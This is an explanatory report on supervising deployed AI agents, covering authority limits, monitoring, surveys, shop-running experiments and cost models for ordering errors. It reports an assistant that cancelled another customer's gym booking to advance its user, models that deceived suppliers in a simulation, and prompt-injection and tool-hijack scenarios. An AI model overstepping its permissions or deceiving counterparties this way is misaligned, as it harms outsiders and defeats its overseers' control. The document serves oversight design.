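# Supervising deployed AI agents: which decisions to automate, how to limit and monitor them, and when to revoke access

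## What supervising a deployed agent involves

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions through software tools. Companies use agents to answer customers, repair software, issue refunds and order stock, and many let them finish this work without a person approving each step. The deployer is the organisation that uses an agent in its own business and is responsible for the results. It must supervise the agent, which involves deciding what the agent may do, watching what it does, stopping it when it goes wrong and repairing the damage.

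Definitions of an agent vary, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says agents commonly plan, decide and act with some independence, over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user has set. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a cycle in which an agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person. In its example, Claude reads photos of receipts from a business trip, picks out each amount and vendor, categorises the expenses and submits them through the company's system, whereas a chatbot might only tell the traveller how to file the claim. If the system flags a hotel charge as over the nightly cap, Claude may notice that it does not know the cap and ask whether to look up the expense policy before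 trying again.

### From the model to the business system

The model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. Suppose a retailer's stock-ordering agent concludes that a shop needs 40 more cases of bottled water.

1. The model writes a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool (here, one that creates purchase orders) and fills in the product, the quantity and the supplier.
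2. The harness reads the message and sends a matching request to an API, or application programming interface, through which one program asks another to do something. This API belongs to the retailer's purchasing system.
3. A credential travels with the request. It is a key or token that proves to the API that the agent may use it.
4. The API checks the credential and any other rules it has. The purchasing system then records the order and sends it to the supplier.
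5. The reply, an order number or an error message, goes back to the model as text, and the model picks its next step.

Some agents operate a computer as a person would, by clicking and typing, instead of calling an API. As IMDA points out, such an agent can take any action that a person could take with the same computer and browser, which makes its possible actions much harder to list.

A credential establishes who is asking and which kinds of request the holder may make, but not whether a particular request is sensible. If the retailer's key allows purchase orders of any size, the purchasing system will accept an order for 4,000 cases just as it would one for 40. Similarly, *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) notes that permission to reach a payments API leaves open which payments the agent may make. Oswal and Cadeddu both work for Aurite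 AI, which builds controls of this kind. A key also does not prove that the right agent is using it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, warns that attackers can steal keys that an organisation never changes, shares among several agents or protects poorly, and then act under the agent's name.

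### Behaviour and authority

An agent's behaviour is distinct from its decision authority. Behaviour includes how often the agent makes mistakes, how it interprets vague requests and whether it asks when it is unsure. Most of this comes from the model, which the developer trained, so the deployer can steer it with written instructions but cannot guarantee it. Decision authority is the set of actions the agent may take without asking, including the limits on those actions. The deployer sets it through the tools, credentials and permissions it gives the agent.

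IMDA makes a related distinction between an agent's "action-space", the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, and its autonomy, the freedom to decide how to reach a goal. An agent that is allowed to search and read any file to diagnose a fault, but not to change any, has considerable autonomy and very little authority.

An agent's behaviour and its access can change separately. When a developer updates a model, the agent's behaviour may change overnight while its credentials stay the same. When a deployer adds a refund tool to an agent that has answered questions well for a year, the agent can now spend money, but it is no more careful than before.

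Oswal and Cadeddu argue that even a perfectly aligned agent, one whose aims match those of the people it serves, needs bounds on its authority, because alignment is a property of the model while authority is a property of the deployment. They argue from design and present no measurements, but a small Australian incident illustrates the point. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. The assistant reserved classes further ahead than the gym permitted and removed another customer from a waiting list. This achieved what the user had asked for, but in a way the user had never explicitly approved, and the assistant could not reverse it. A booking system that refused changes to other customers' entries would have prevented the removal, however the assistant understood its task.

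Bad instructions can also cause failures. An agent that seems to have malfunctioned is often correctly following a bad plan, according to an essay for the technology publisher O'Reilly by a writer whose company, Redpanda, builds infrastructure for agents. Somebody gave the agent an underspecified goal, and it did not question it as a colleague might.

Attackers can also exploit an agent that otherwise works as intended. One technique is prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in an email or web page that the agent has to read. The six agencies describe another route in a hypothetical case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action ran under a trusted identity.

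Behaviour and authority need separate attention because they affect different parts of the expected loss from an agent. That loss is roughly the number of actions the agent takes, times the chance that an action is wrong, times the cost of a wrong action. A better model lowers the chance of error, limits on authority hold down the cost of each error, and rate limits hold down the number of actions. An agent that places 10,000 orders a month and gets one in a thousand wrong still produces ten wrong orders a month, and the model's quality has little effect on whether each costs a few hundred dollars or a few hundred thousand. Limits also have drawbacks. Anthropic notes that an agent that stops at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful.

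### Neither an employee nor an ordinary program

The controls companies use for employees and conventional software are poorly suited to agents. An engineer can read a conventional program's code and list the places where it calls other systems. An agent's model chooses each action and its details at run time, so nobody can write the full list beforehand. Employees also choose their own actions, but they work at human speed, and the company vetted them before hiring them. According to the O'Reilly essay, a confused agent acts on its misunderstanding in every system it can reach before anyone notices. IMDA adds that agents' speed makes it hard for any oversight mechanism to catch an unauthorised action before it does harm.

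A copy of an agent may also exist for only a single task, whereas an employee stays for years and a conventional service runs for months. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that if a control relies on a person registering the agent first, people will either skip it or find it such a bottleneck that they run agents outside it. Some agents start others, known as sub-agents, to handle parts of a job in parallel. Anyone who can call an API can create an agent, so a company can list only the agents it has noticed. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent governance has an off switch problem*, reports on a November survey of 214 leaders that the polling platform Gather ran for the company NewCore. Most were confident that they could list every agent at their company, but six in ten of those confident leaders had, in the past year, found one that their security staff had not approved or did not know about.

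At most of the companies in NewCore's survey, agents can sign in with the credentials of the employee they work for. When an agent does this, the logs record its actions as the employee's, and an investigator cannot later tell which of them acted.

### How much agents do without sign-off

No neutral count exists. Most of the figures come from companies that sell AI, controls for AI or advice about it, and they seem at first to contradict one another.

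The largest recent survey specifically about agents is by EY (2026), a professional services firm that advises companies on AI, with the research company Oxford Economics. It questioned 1,754 senior business and government leaders. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. Agents could start financial transactions at 21% of organisations and sign and execute contracts at 19%. Only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery in place for most or all of their agents.

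Other surveys point the same way, with weaker evidence:

- Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, covers 3,600 decision-makers whom the research firm Vanson Bourne polled. More than half said their teams' AI could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes with no human approval. The article names no sponsor, though it quotes the chief executive of the consultancy Avanade. The question covered chatbots and older process automation as well as agents, and managers were describing what they believed about their own teams.
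- The software vendor Gravitee surveyed 750 technology leaders at US and UK firms. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Millions of AI agents are running unsupervised, survey warns*, they reported 7.2 million agents, of which 2.4 million could decide and act without approval.
- In NewCore's survey, agents already did most of their work without a human signing off at more than a quarter of companies.

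Other findings show companies being more cautious. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports, from the publisher's own research, that 90% of retailers and every wholesale firm limited agents to looking things up. HFS Research and the services company Genpact surveyed 545 executives and found that nearly 80% ran agentic systems in assisted or supervised modes, with people keeping approval over key decisions. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on an August poll by the news site VentureBeat of 140 of its own readers and panel members. Among those whose organisations used autonomous agents, 32% already let some low-risk agents change live systems without human review. The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future had risen from 20% in July to 42%. Both samples were self-selected,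 so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

Much of the contradiction between the surveys comes from differences in what they asked. A company can truthfully report that some of its agents run unattended and also that people approve its key decisions. Together, the surveys suggest that agents commonly act unsupervised on small matters, and that a substantial minority of large organisations also let them do so on matters involving money and contracts. According to PYMNTS's figures, a retailer that lets an agent place orders has gone further than most retailers.

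Records of actual use avoid the weaknesses of opinion polls but have their own. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined nearly a million tool calls that customers' agents made with Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures have limitations, since Claude classified the calls, the data cover one supplier's customers, and nearly half the calls were for software engineering. Anthropic also studied its programming agent, Claude Code, and found that new users let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions.

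*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* describes the product when its default was for users to approve each action by hand. According to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), Anthropic has since announced that from 14 August a separate classifier would judge each action by default in new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

### The tasks in order, and who does them

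Supervising a deployed agent involves eight tasks, which four roles share. The business owner is accountable for the result the agent works towards, engineers build and connect the agent, the security team controls identities and access, and reviewers judge individual actions.

| Task | What it settles | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| Choose decisions | Which decisions the agent may take and which stay with people | Business owner |
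| Set limits | The amounts, suppliers, data and systems within the agent's reach | Engineer, using the owner's figures |
| Place approvals | Which actions wait for a person, and for whom | Business owner, with reviewers |
| Monitor | Whether actions and their results look right | Engineer for the alerts, reviewers for samples |
| Adjust authority | Whether the record justifies more freedom or less | Business owner |
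| Stop | When to halt the agent, and how | Whoever is on duty, under rules the owner wrote beforehand |
| Cut off | Withdrawing credentials and confirming that no work is still running | Security team |
| Repair | Cancelling, refunding and restoring | Business owner, with engineers |

The sequence matters because later tasks rely on earlier ones. Reviewers cannot say that an order broke the rules if nobody set any, and the security team cannot withdraw an agent's credential without cutting off the dozen other agents that share it. The first task is often unfinished. Deloitte's 2026 survey on AI in business found that about 80% of organisations lacked mature governance for agents, which includes clear boundaries between the decisions an agent may take alone and those that need approval. Gather asked the 214 leaders it surveyed what their agents could do without sign-off and, a few minutes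 later, what ought to require it. Half named at least one of the same actions in both answers.

With four roles involved, some responsibilities can easily end up with no one. In the Vanson Bourne poll, 37% said that AI had confused who owns a decision. An early version of Singapore's framework, summarised by the law firm CMS in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, advised tying agents to a human user or a department that authorises their actions. A department is probably too loose, because somebody has to take the call at night and have the power to halt purchasing. According to the O'Reilly essay, the trail from any action should lead to a specific person who authorised the task. Some evidence supports naming an owner. Two in three leaders in NewCore's survey could not cut an agent off in a single step, but companies with a named owner for every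 agent were almost three times as likely to be able to. The survey cannot show which came first, and well-run companies may do both.

NewCore's chief executive, Zohar Alon, proposes a rule of "no owner, no credential". He would put the owner's name on the agent's identity record, since a spreadsheet goes out of date the day the owner leaves. The natural owner for the retailer's ordering agent is the head of purchasing, who knows what a normal order looks like and is already responsible for the stock budget.

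## How an ordering agent can buy the wrong stock at scale

Andon Labs, an AI safety and research company in San Francisco, puts AI agents in charge of small businesses to see what they do with real money. Two of these businesses, a gift shop and a café, show how an agent ends up buying things that nobody needs. The mistakes cost little because the businesses are tiny, but a large retailer's agent could make similar ones hundreds of times a day.

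### Agents in charge of small shops

Andon Market opened in San Francisco on 10 April 2026. According to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, the founders of Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and put $100,000 in a bank account. They gave a debit card to an agent called Luna, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and told it to turn a profit. The agent hired the staff and chose the stock, which included jars of honey, four copies of a book about mushrooms and far too many candles. It also bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff toilet and listed them as merchandise. The shop had lost $13,000 by the time the report appeared.

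Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGATE article saying that the $100,000 was down to $60,000 by September. If the rent came out of the same account, five months of it would explain most of the fall, so the odd purchases were probably a small part of the loss.

Accounts differ on how freely the agent could buy. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post by the agent, describes dozens of decisions a day, including inventory orders, and says most involved no human input. The SFGATE reporter wrote that people still had to rubber-stamp everything. An agent's description of its own work is weak evidence, but Andon Labs may also have changed the arrangement between the two accounts.

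Andon Café opened in Stockholm, also in April 2026, under an agent called Mona that ran on Google's Gemini. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) puts its starting budget at a little over $21,000. Less than $5,000 remained in May, although much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs. The agent ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves, four first-aid kits and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. It bought far too much bread on some days and missed the bakeries' deadlines on others, when the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

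PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the agent also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. Within 48 hours, it placed ten separate orders with one supplier of disposable goods, which wasted $106 in delivery fees. Tuutti (2026), *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reported in November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. At one napkin per sale, 6,000 napkins would last more than 600 days.

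The agent's mistakes also caused trouble for its suppliers. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' own account, which says the agent often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change a mistaken order. Willison objects that the suppliers never agreed to take part in an experiment. He thinks a person should check any outgoing action that affects others.

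In an earlier experiment, Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Willison's *Project Vend* reproduces the agent's instructions, which said there was room for about 30 of each product and told it not to place orders "excessively larger than this". An instruction like this leaves the model to judge what is excessive.

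The agent reordered ordinary stock competently when supplies ran low. Its worst purchase began when an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others followed. The agent bought a lot of metal cubes and, without researching prices, offered them for less than it had paid. The shop's value had its steepest fall at that time.

### What the operators blamed

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributes the café's ordering problems to the agent's limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. When old orders drop out of it, the agent has no record of what it has bought. This would explain ten orders to one supplier in two days, and perhaps the candles too, since the founders also criticised the memory of the shop's agent. It does not explain the eggs, because in that case the agent lacked a basic fact about the kitchen.

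Anthropic also found memory a substantial problem in Project Vend, but it named other causes. The agent lacked useful business tools, and Anthropic suspected that training it as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to give customers what they asked for.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that addressed several of these causes. Anthropic used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and an inventory system that always showed what the agent had paid for each item. It also told the agent to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks in which the shop lost money became rare. Anthropic considers the required research one of the most effective changes, but it made so many changes together that nobody can say how much each contributed. The agent still had no way to pay for anything, so a person checked every purchase.

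Anthropic added a second agent to act as chief executive and impose financial discipline, but this did not help much. The second agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model and, in Anthropic's view, shared many of the same blind spots.

These were small experiments with loose limits. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven vending machines in its network and just over $14,000 in total sales. The café's agent had instructions to be profitable and friendly and to work out the operational details itself. Andon Labs wanted to expose failures while protecting its staff from them, so the company itself employed the shop's workers and guaranteed their pay (Fortune, 2026). A retailer with an existing purchasing department would normally start with much tighter rules, so these cases show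 which mistakes can happen but not how often a retailer should expect them.

The models have also improved since. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports on a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and a vending machine and trades for a year. The three models ended with between $9,235 and $14,428 on average, but all three deceived their suppliers. Results with real customers were worse. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test that Andon Labs began on 30 November 2026, in which three of the newest models each ran five businesses, with $1,000 per business. All 15 businesses lost money. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89, but made no sales. Three days is too short to judge a business, but the result gives no reason to think that better models have made supervision unnecessary.

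### How ordering errors grow along a supply chain

The shops' records are anecdotes, and each shop ran only once. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent's orders vary when it faces the same situation repeatedly.

The study used the Beer Game, a simulation from the 1960s that many business schools teach with. Four players form a chain: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week every player decides how many cases of beer to order from the next player up. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs a player $0.50 a week, and each case it owes but cannot deliver costs $1.00. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. Human players often overlook the beer already on its way and order more, so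 a small rise in demand can cause wild swings in orders at the factory, known as the bullwhip effect.

Long and colleagues put an AI model in all four positions and ran the same 25-week game 30 times. In every run, customers bought four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. The prompts and rules also stayed the same, so any difference between runs came from the models. The table gives the total cost for the whole chain. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation across runs as a share of the average.

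| Model in all four positions | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after further training | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

With GPT-5 mini, the worst run cost more than twice the average. A company that had tested the agent once or twice might well have missed this.

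The paper's name for the growth of such variation is "agent bullwhip". Write q(k, t) for the order that position k places in week t, with k running from 1 for the retailer to 4 for the factory, and Var for the variance across runs. Agent bullwhip occurs when either of these holds:

- Var q(k, t) > Var q(k−1, t), so that orders vary more further up the chain
- Var q(k, t+1) > Var q(k, t), so that one player's orders vary more as the weeks pass

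Both happened with Qwen-3 4B. In week 15, the retailer's orders barely differed from run to run, while the distributor's and the factory's differed widely. The researchers then held customer demand at four cases a week for the whole game to test whether the change in demand had caused this. The orders still varied in the same pattern.

A simplified mathematical model in the paper explains why. Each player forecasts the orders it will receive and buys enough to cover θ weeks of them. The forecast gives a weight of λ to the most recent order and the rest to older ones. Random variation in one player's orders then grows at each step up the chain, and its variance is multiplied by at least

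Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

With three weeks of cover and a weight of 0.2, Γ is 2.6. The factory is three steps above the retailer, so variation that starts with the retailer reaches the factory with at least 2.6³, or 17.6, times the variance, which makes the typical swing about four times as large. The model permits negative orders, which no real player can place, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but do not predict how a real chain would behave.

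A common fix for an erratic model is to ask it the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 answers for each order and then with 100, and the orders varied about as much as before. They concluded that the models had no sound ordering policy and made systematic errors, such as overreacting to backlogs or neglecting beer already on its way. Giving agents data on stock and deliveries in progress helped little and often made the swings worse. A fuller record of past orders might therefore not have been enough to fix the café agent's ordering.

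Further training did help. The researchers had Qwen-3 4B play groups of simulated games with randomly generated demand, and trained it to favour decisions that led to lower costs than others in the same group. A single model learned from all four positions. Its average cost in the standard game fell by 40%, its worst run cost less than half as much as before, and no order reached 100 cases. Training a separate model for each position, on that position's costs alone, made the chain perform worse than no training. Most deployers cannot retrain the models they use, but a simple spending cap cut the untrained model's average cost by 22% and reduced its variation to 12%.

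Long and colleagues also report that, in a 20-week version of the game, their best set-up cost 80% less than the average student team. That average is misleading because four of the 11 teams spent more than $4,700 each. The best agents spent $652, still much less than the median team's $1,735. The study used small, older models, so the exact percentages may not hold for current ones. The main lesson for a deployer is that an agent can beat people on average and still place some very bad orders.

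### The retailer and its fault

The rest of the costs are easier to follow with an invented retailer whose agent orders all its stock. Each line of an order lists one product with its quantity and price. The agent places 20,000 lines a day worth $150 each, or $3.0 million a day.

One supplier sells its goods in packs of 12, and the agent misreads the packs as single units. If a shop needs 12 bottles of shampoo at $12.50 each, the correct order is one pack, for $150. The agent enters a quantity of 12, and the supplier sends 12 packs, or 144 bottles, for $1,800. The fault affects 2% of order lines, or 400 a day, and each costs $1,650 more than it should.

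- Excess per day: 400 × $1,650 = $660,000
- Excess per hour: $660,000 ÷ 24 = $27,500

A better memory would not help this agent. Its records show 12 bottles on the way, the number the shop needed, so it has no reason to suspect a mistake until the goods arrive or someone checks the spending.

Excess orders are the value of the goods that the retailer orders beyond its needs, before it cancels or resells any of them. They build up at the hourly rate from the first wrong order to the last. That period has three parts: someone has to notice the fault, someone has to decide to stop the agent, and the stop has to take effect. This gives the formula

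excess orders = hourly rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to cut off)

If the fault begins at 6 p.m. on Friday and the last wrong order goes out at 6 p.m. on Monday, the three parts add up to 72 hours, and the excess is 72 × $27,500, or $1.98 million. If they add up to four hours with the same agent and the same fault, the excess is $110,000.

The retailer does not lose the whole amount, because it can cancel some orders, return some goods and sell others:

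loss = excess orders × share not recovered

If it fails to recover 30%, the loss is $594,000 after 72 hours and $33,000 after four hours. In practice the gap would probably be wider, because suppliers can more easily cancel orders they haven't packed yet.

The formula assumes the agent orders at a steady pace, day and night. If it sent each day's orders in a single nightly batch, the excess would grow by $660,000 each night. Stopping the agent four hours after a batch would prevent the next batch but wouldn't undo the one already sent. The formula also leaves out warehouse space, staff time and the trouble the mistake causes the supplier.

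Each of the supervision tasks acts on at least one of the five terms:

| Term | What reduces it |
|---|---|
| Hourly rate | Leaving riskier orders to people; caps that refuse oversized orders; approval for unusual ones; giving an unproven agent fewer lines to handle |
| Time to detect | Monitoring of orders and of what arrives |
| Time to decide | Rules, written beforehand, about when to pause the agent and who may do it |
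| Time to cut off | Credentials that the security team can withdraw at once, and a check that no queued orders still go out |
| Share not recovered | Prompt cancellation, returns and resale |

Each hour saved on detection, decision or cut-off avoids the same $27,500 loss, so it usually makes sense to shorten the longest delay first. If 70 of the 72 hours pass before anyone notices the fault, deciding and cutting off the agent instantly would save only $55,000 of the $1.98 million. Reducing the hourly loss helps however long the fault lasts. A cap of $1,000 per line would block all the faulty orders, even if nobody was watching.

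### Why one repeated fault is worse than scattered errors

Knowing that an agent gets 2% of its lines wrong is not enough to judge it, because the harm also depends on how the errors are related. Imagine a second agent that also gets 400 lines wrong each day, but through unrelated slips, each equally likely to be $30 too high or $30 too low. Most of the differences cancel out in the retailer's total spending. The typical net effect of independent errors like these is the size of one error times the square root of their number, here $30 × 20, or $600 a day. Orders that are too small still do harm, since shops run out of goods, but even if every slip went the same way, the total would be only $12,000 a day.

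The pack fault costs $660,000 a day partly because each error is larger and partly because every error goes in the same direction. If 400 errors are the same size, their total is 20 times as large when they all go one way as it typically is when each is equally likely to go either way. The gap widens over time, because the total grows in proportion to the number of errors in the first case but only with the square root of that number in the second.

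Some obvious checks also fail when an agent keeps making the same mistake. If it consistently misreads the supplier's packs, it will probably misread them again when asked to confirm an order, just as sampling 100 answers per decision did not make the Beer Game agents' ordering steadier. A second agent on the same model may well misread them too, as Project Vend's chief executive agent missed the same kinds of problems as the shopkeeper agent.

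The surplus is also harder to get rid of, because the retailer has 12 times the quantity its shops wanted of a limited range of products from one supplier. If the order for each product was meant to last a month, the retailer now has a year's supply, which its customers won't buy quickly. The supplier may mistake the surge for real demand and order more from its own suppliers, which makes it less willing to accept a cancellation.

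Because these errors share a single cause, they are easier to correct once someone finds it. Changing how the agent reads that supplier's packs fixes all 400 lines a day, whereas unrelated errors would each need their own correction.

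## Choosing which decisions to automate

Ordering stock involves several kinds of decisions. A buyer at the retailer reorders shampoo when it runs low, tries another supplier when the usual one has none, adds products to the range and signs contracts with new suppliers. A mistake in reordering shampoo might cost $60, while a bad contract might cost $40,000. If the retailer puts an agent in charge of all purchasing, the agent has the same freedom in both cases.

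### Listing the decisions

The head of purchasing can start a list of decisions from purchasing records and the agent's tools. The records show which decisions buyers have made in recent months, and the tools show what else the agent could do, including things no buyer would think of trying. Each entry should name an action and its conditions, such as "reorder a stocked item from its current supplier in the usual quantity". If some cases under an entry could cost far more than others, the entry should be split.

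A task may need splitting if nobody can easily check the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes that whoever delegates a task should keep dividing it until the available checks can verify each part. "Find a good supplier" is hard to verify, but a buyer can quickly confirm that a supplier is a registered company and that its quote is below the current price. A person still has to judge whether the supplier will be reliable in a year.

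However, splitting a large purchase into small orders can hide its size. Twenty orders of $500 may each count as routine, but together they commit $10,000 to one supplier. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and its five partner agencies want controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving on to riskier ones by itself. The retailer's list should therefore cover running totals as well as single orders.

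Some decisions don't need an agent. The six agencies suggest that organisations consider cutting out low-value processes, and IMDA points out that a fixed workflow suits some tasks better. For example, if a product sells at a steady rate, an ordinary program can reorder it whenever stock falls below a set level, and an engineer can check that program in advance. Tomašev and colleagues add that when tasks are short, predictable and unimportant, the overhead of careful delegation may exceed their value.

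### Scoring each decision

Six questions help separate the decisions an agent can make alone from those that need a person. The table gives the answers for two of the retailer's decisions, assuming a reviewer's time costs $40 an hour.

| Question | Reorder a stocked item | Accept a new supplier |
|---|---|---|
| How much does one error cost? | About $60 | About $40,000 |
| Can the retailer undo it? | Usually, until the supplier packs the order | Only on the contract's terms |
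| How soon does an error show? | On delivery, two days later | Often after months |
| What does a check cost? | $2, for three minutes | $50, for 75 minutes |
| How often does the decision recur? | 20,000 times a day | Twice a week |
| Would errors repeat together? | Yes, if the agent misreads a supplier's packs | Sometimes, if it keeps overlooking the same clause |

Published schemes give most weight to the size of the loss and whether it can be reversed. The six agencies ask organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. IMDA adds factors such as access to sensitive data and the complexity of the task, and Tomašev and colleagues list 11 characteristics of a task, including how easily someone can verify the outcome. None of these lists includes how often a decision recurs, which is a serious gap for an ordering agent. A $150 reorder looks low-risk on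 all of them, but the retailer's pack fault causes 400 such orders a day. Elsewhere, IMDA describes the danger using the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure and then reorders far too much or too little.

Whether an action can be reversed often depends on how soon someone notices the mistake. An agent that books a meeting for the wrong day can move it, as IMDA notes, whereas a contract or sale creates obligations that are harder to undo. A purchase order falls between the two, because the retailer can cancel it until the supplier packs the goods. If the supplier packs within six hours and nobody notices the wrong quantity until delivery, the order is irreversible in practice.

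Whether to automate a decision also depends on what the agent has the power to do. According to Android Authority, a user who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked whether his AI assistant could move him up. The assistant tested the booking system, found that it could cancel other people's reservations, and removed the person at the top of the list, which moved the user up to third. It then told him what it had done, but knowing about the error immediately didn't help him undo it. The gym's staff presumably could have restored the other customer's place.

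ASD (2026) calls this specification gaming, a shortcut that meets the stated goal but not the user's intention. A list of decisions would have separated "book a class for the user" from "change another customer's booking".

### When a review pays for itself

Human review takes time, so it makes sense only where it prevents a larger loss. Let p be the chance that a decision is wrong, L the loss from a wrong decision, q the share of errors that a reviewer catches and c the cost of a review. Without review, the expected loss per decision is p × L. With review, the retailer pays c every time and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − q) × L. Review is cheaper when

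p × q × L > c

Suppose that reviewers catch 70% of errors, and that the agent gets 0.5% of routine order lines and 3% of new supplier contracts wrong.

- Routine order line: 0.005 × 0.7 × $60 = $0.21, compared with $2 for a review
- New supplier contract: 0.03 × 0.7 × $40,000 = $840, compared with $50 for a review

The retailer should let the agent place routine lines by itself and have a person review every new contract. Reviewing all 20,000 daily lines would take 1,000 hours and cost $40,000, but would prevent only $4,200 of losses. At the same error rate, a $2 review would break even if an error cost about $571, or $2 ÷ (0.005 × 0.7).

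The cost of a review, c, includes any losses from delay, such as the sales a shop loses when it runs out of bread while an order waits for approval. The retailer should also estimate q carefully, because a reviewer with hundreds of orders will probably catch a smaller share of the errors than one with ten.

The rule assumes that an agent makes the decision, so the retailer should also compare the agent with a buyer who does the whole task. A buyer who spends three minutes on each line and gets 1% wrong costs $2.60 a line in time and errors. The unreviewed agent costs $0.30 a line in errors, plus the cost of running its model and software. For high-stakes tasks, Tomašev and colleagues expect that the cost of rigorous monitoring could make a person the cheaper option.

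### Where the rule fails

The retailer rarely knows p in advance, especially with a new agent. It can still calculate the value of p at which the answer changes, which is c ÷ (q × L). For a routine line this is about 4.8%, more than nine times the estimate, so automation is a reasonable choice even if the estimate is several times too low. For a new contract it is about 0.18%, or one error in 560. At two contracts a week, signing 560 would take more than five years, so the retailer's own records are unlikely to show that the agent is good enough to go unreviewed.

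A single value of p, the error rate, also hides errors that occur together. While the pack fault lasts, it adds 400 errors to the day's 20,000 lines, and each costs $495 after the retailer recovers 70% of the $1,650 excess. A review that caught 70% of these errors would be worth $6.93 per line (0.02 × 0.7 × $495), well above its $2 cost. But nobody knows that the fault has begun, and a reviewer will probably approve an order that shows 12 bottles for a shop that needs 12, so q, the share of errors that review catches, may be close to zero.

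However, catching one of these errors would be worth far more than $495. In the 72-hour example, the fault costs $594,000, and a reviewer who recognised it in the first wrong line could prevent nearly all of that loss. Reviewers' time is therefore better spent where a shared error would start. For example, they could compare the first order for a product in a new pack size with the supplier's price list.

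Averages are a poor guide to losses that could ruin the company. If one line in 10 million contained an error worth $5 million, the expected benefit of reviewing each line would rise by only $0.35, which is not enough to justify review under the rule. But the retailer places 7.3 million lines a year, so it would have roughly an even chance of such a loss in any year. Reviewing every line would cost $14.6 million a year. Having the purchasing system refuse orders above a certain size would be much cheaper.

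The rule can also leave out harm to outsiders, because companies tend to count only their own losses in L. In the gym incident, the user gained a place and lost nothing, so by his figures a review had no value, but the customer who had been at the top of the list was harmed. ASD recommends that a person review, approve and monitor an agent's actions, particularly where it may interact with other users or outside services. The retailer could try to price the harm to a small bakery when the agent cancels bread that is already in the oven, but requiring approval for any such cancellation would be simpler.

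### Automating part of a decision

The retailer can also automate only part of a decision. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that machines can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. Each stage can be automated fully, partly or not at all. In the table, the agent performs every stage up to the one named, and a person does the rest.

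| Agent's last stage | What the agent does at this stage | What a person still does | How errors get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Collects figures on sales, stock and deliveries | Forecasts demand, chooses the quantity and sends the order | The figures are wrong or incomplete |
| Analysing | Forecasts what each shop will need | Chooses the quantity and sends the order | The buyer cannot see how the agent reached its forecast |
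| Deciding | Chooses the supplier and quantity | Sends or rejects the order | The buyer sends it without checking |
| Acting | Sends the order | Looks at the results afterwards | The order takes effect before anyone looks |

A person who takes over at a late stage may not be able to correct an earlier error. If the agent misreads the supplier's pack size during its analysis and tells the buyer only that a shop needs "12", the buyer has nothing to check that number against. A retailer that automates analysis but not the decision should therefore show the buyer the underlying data, including the pack size.

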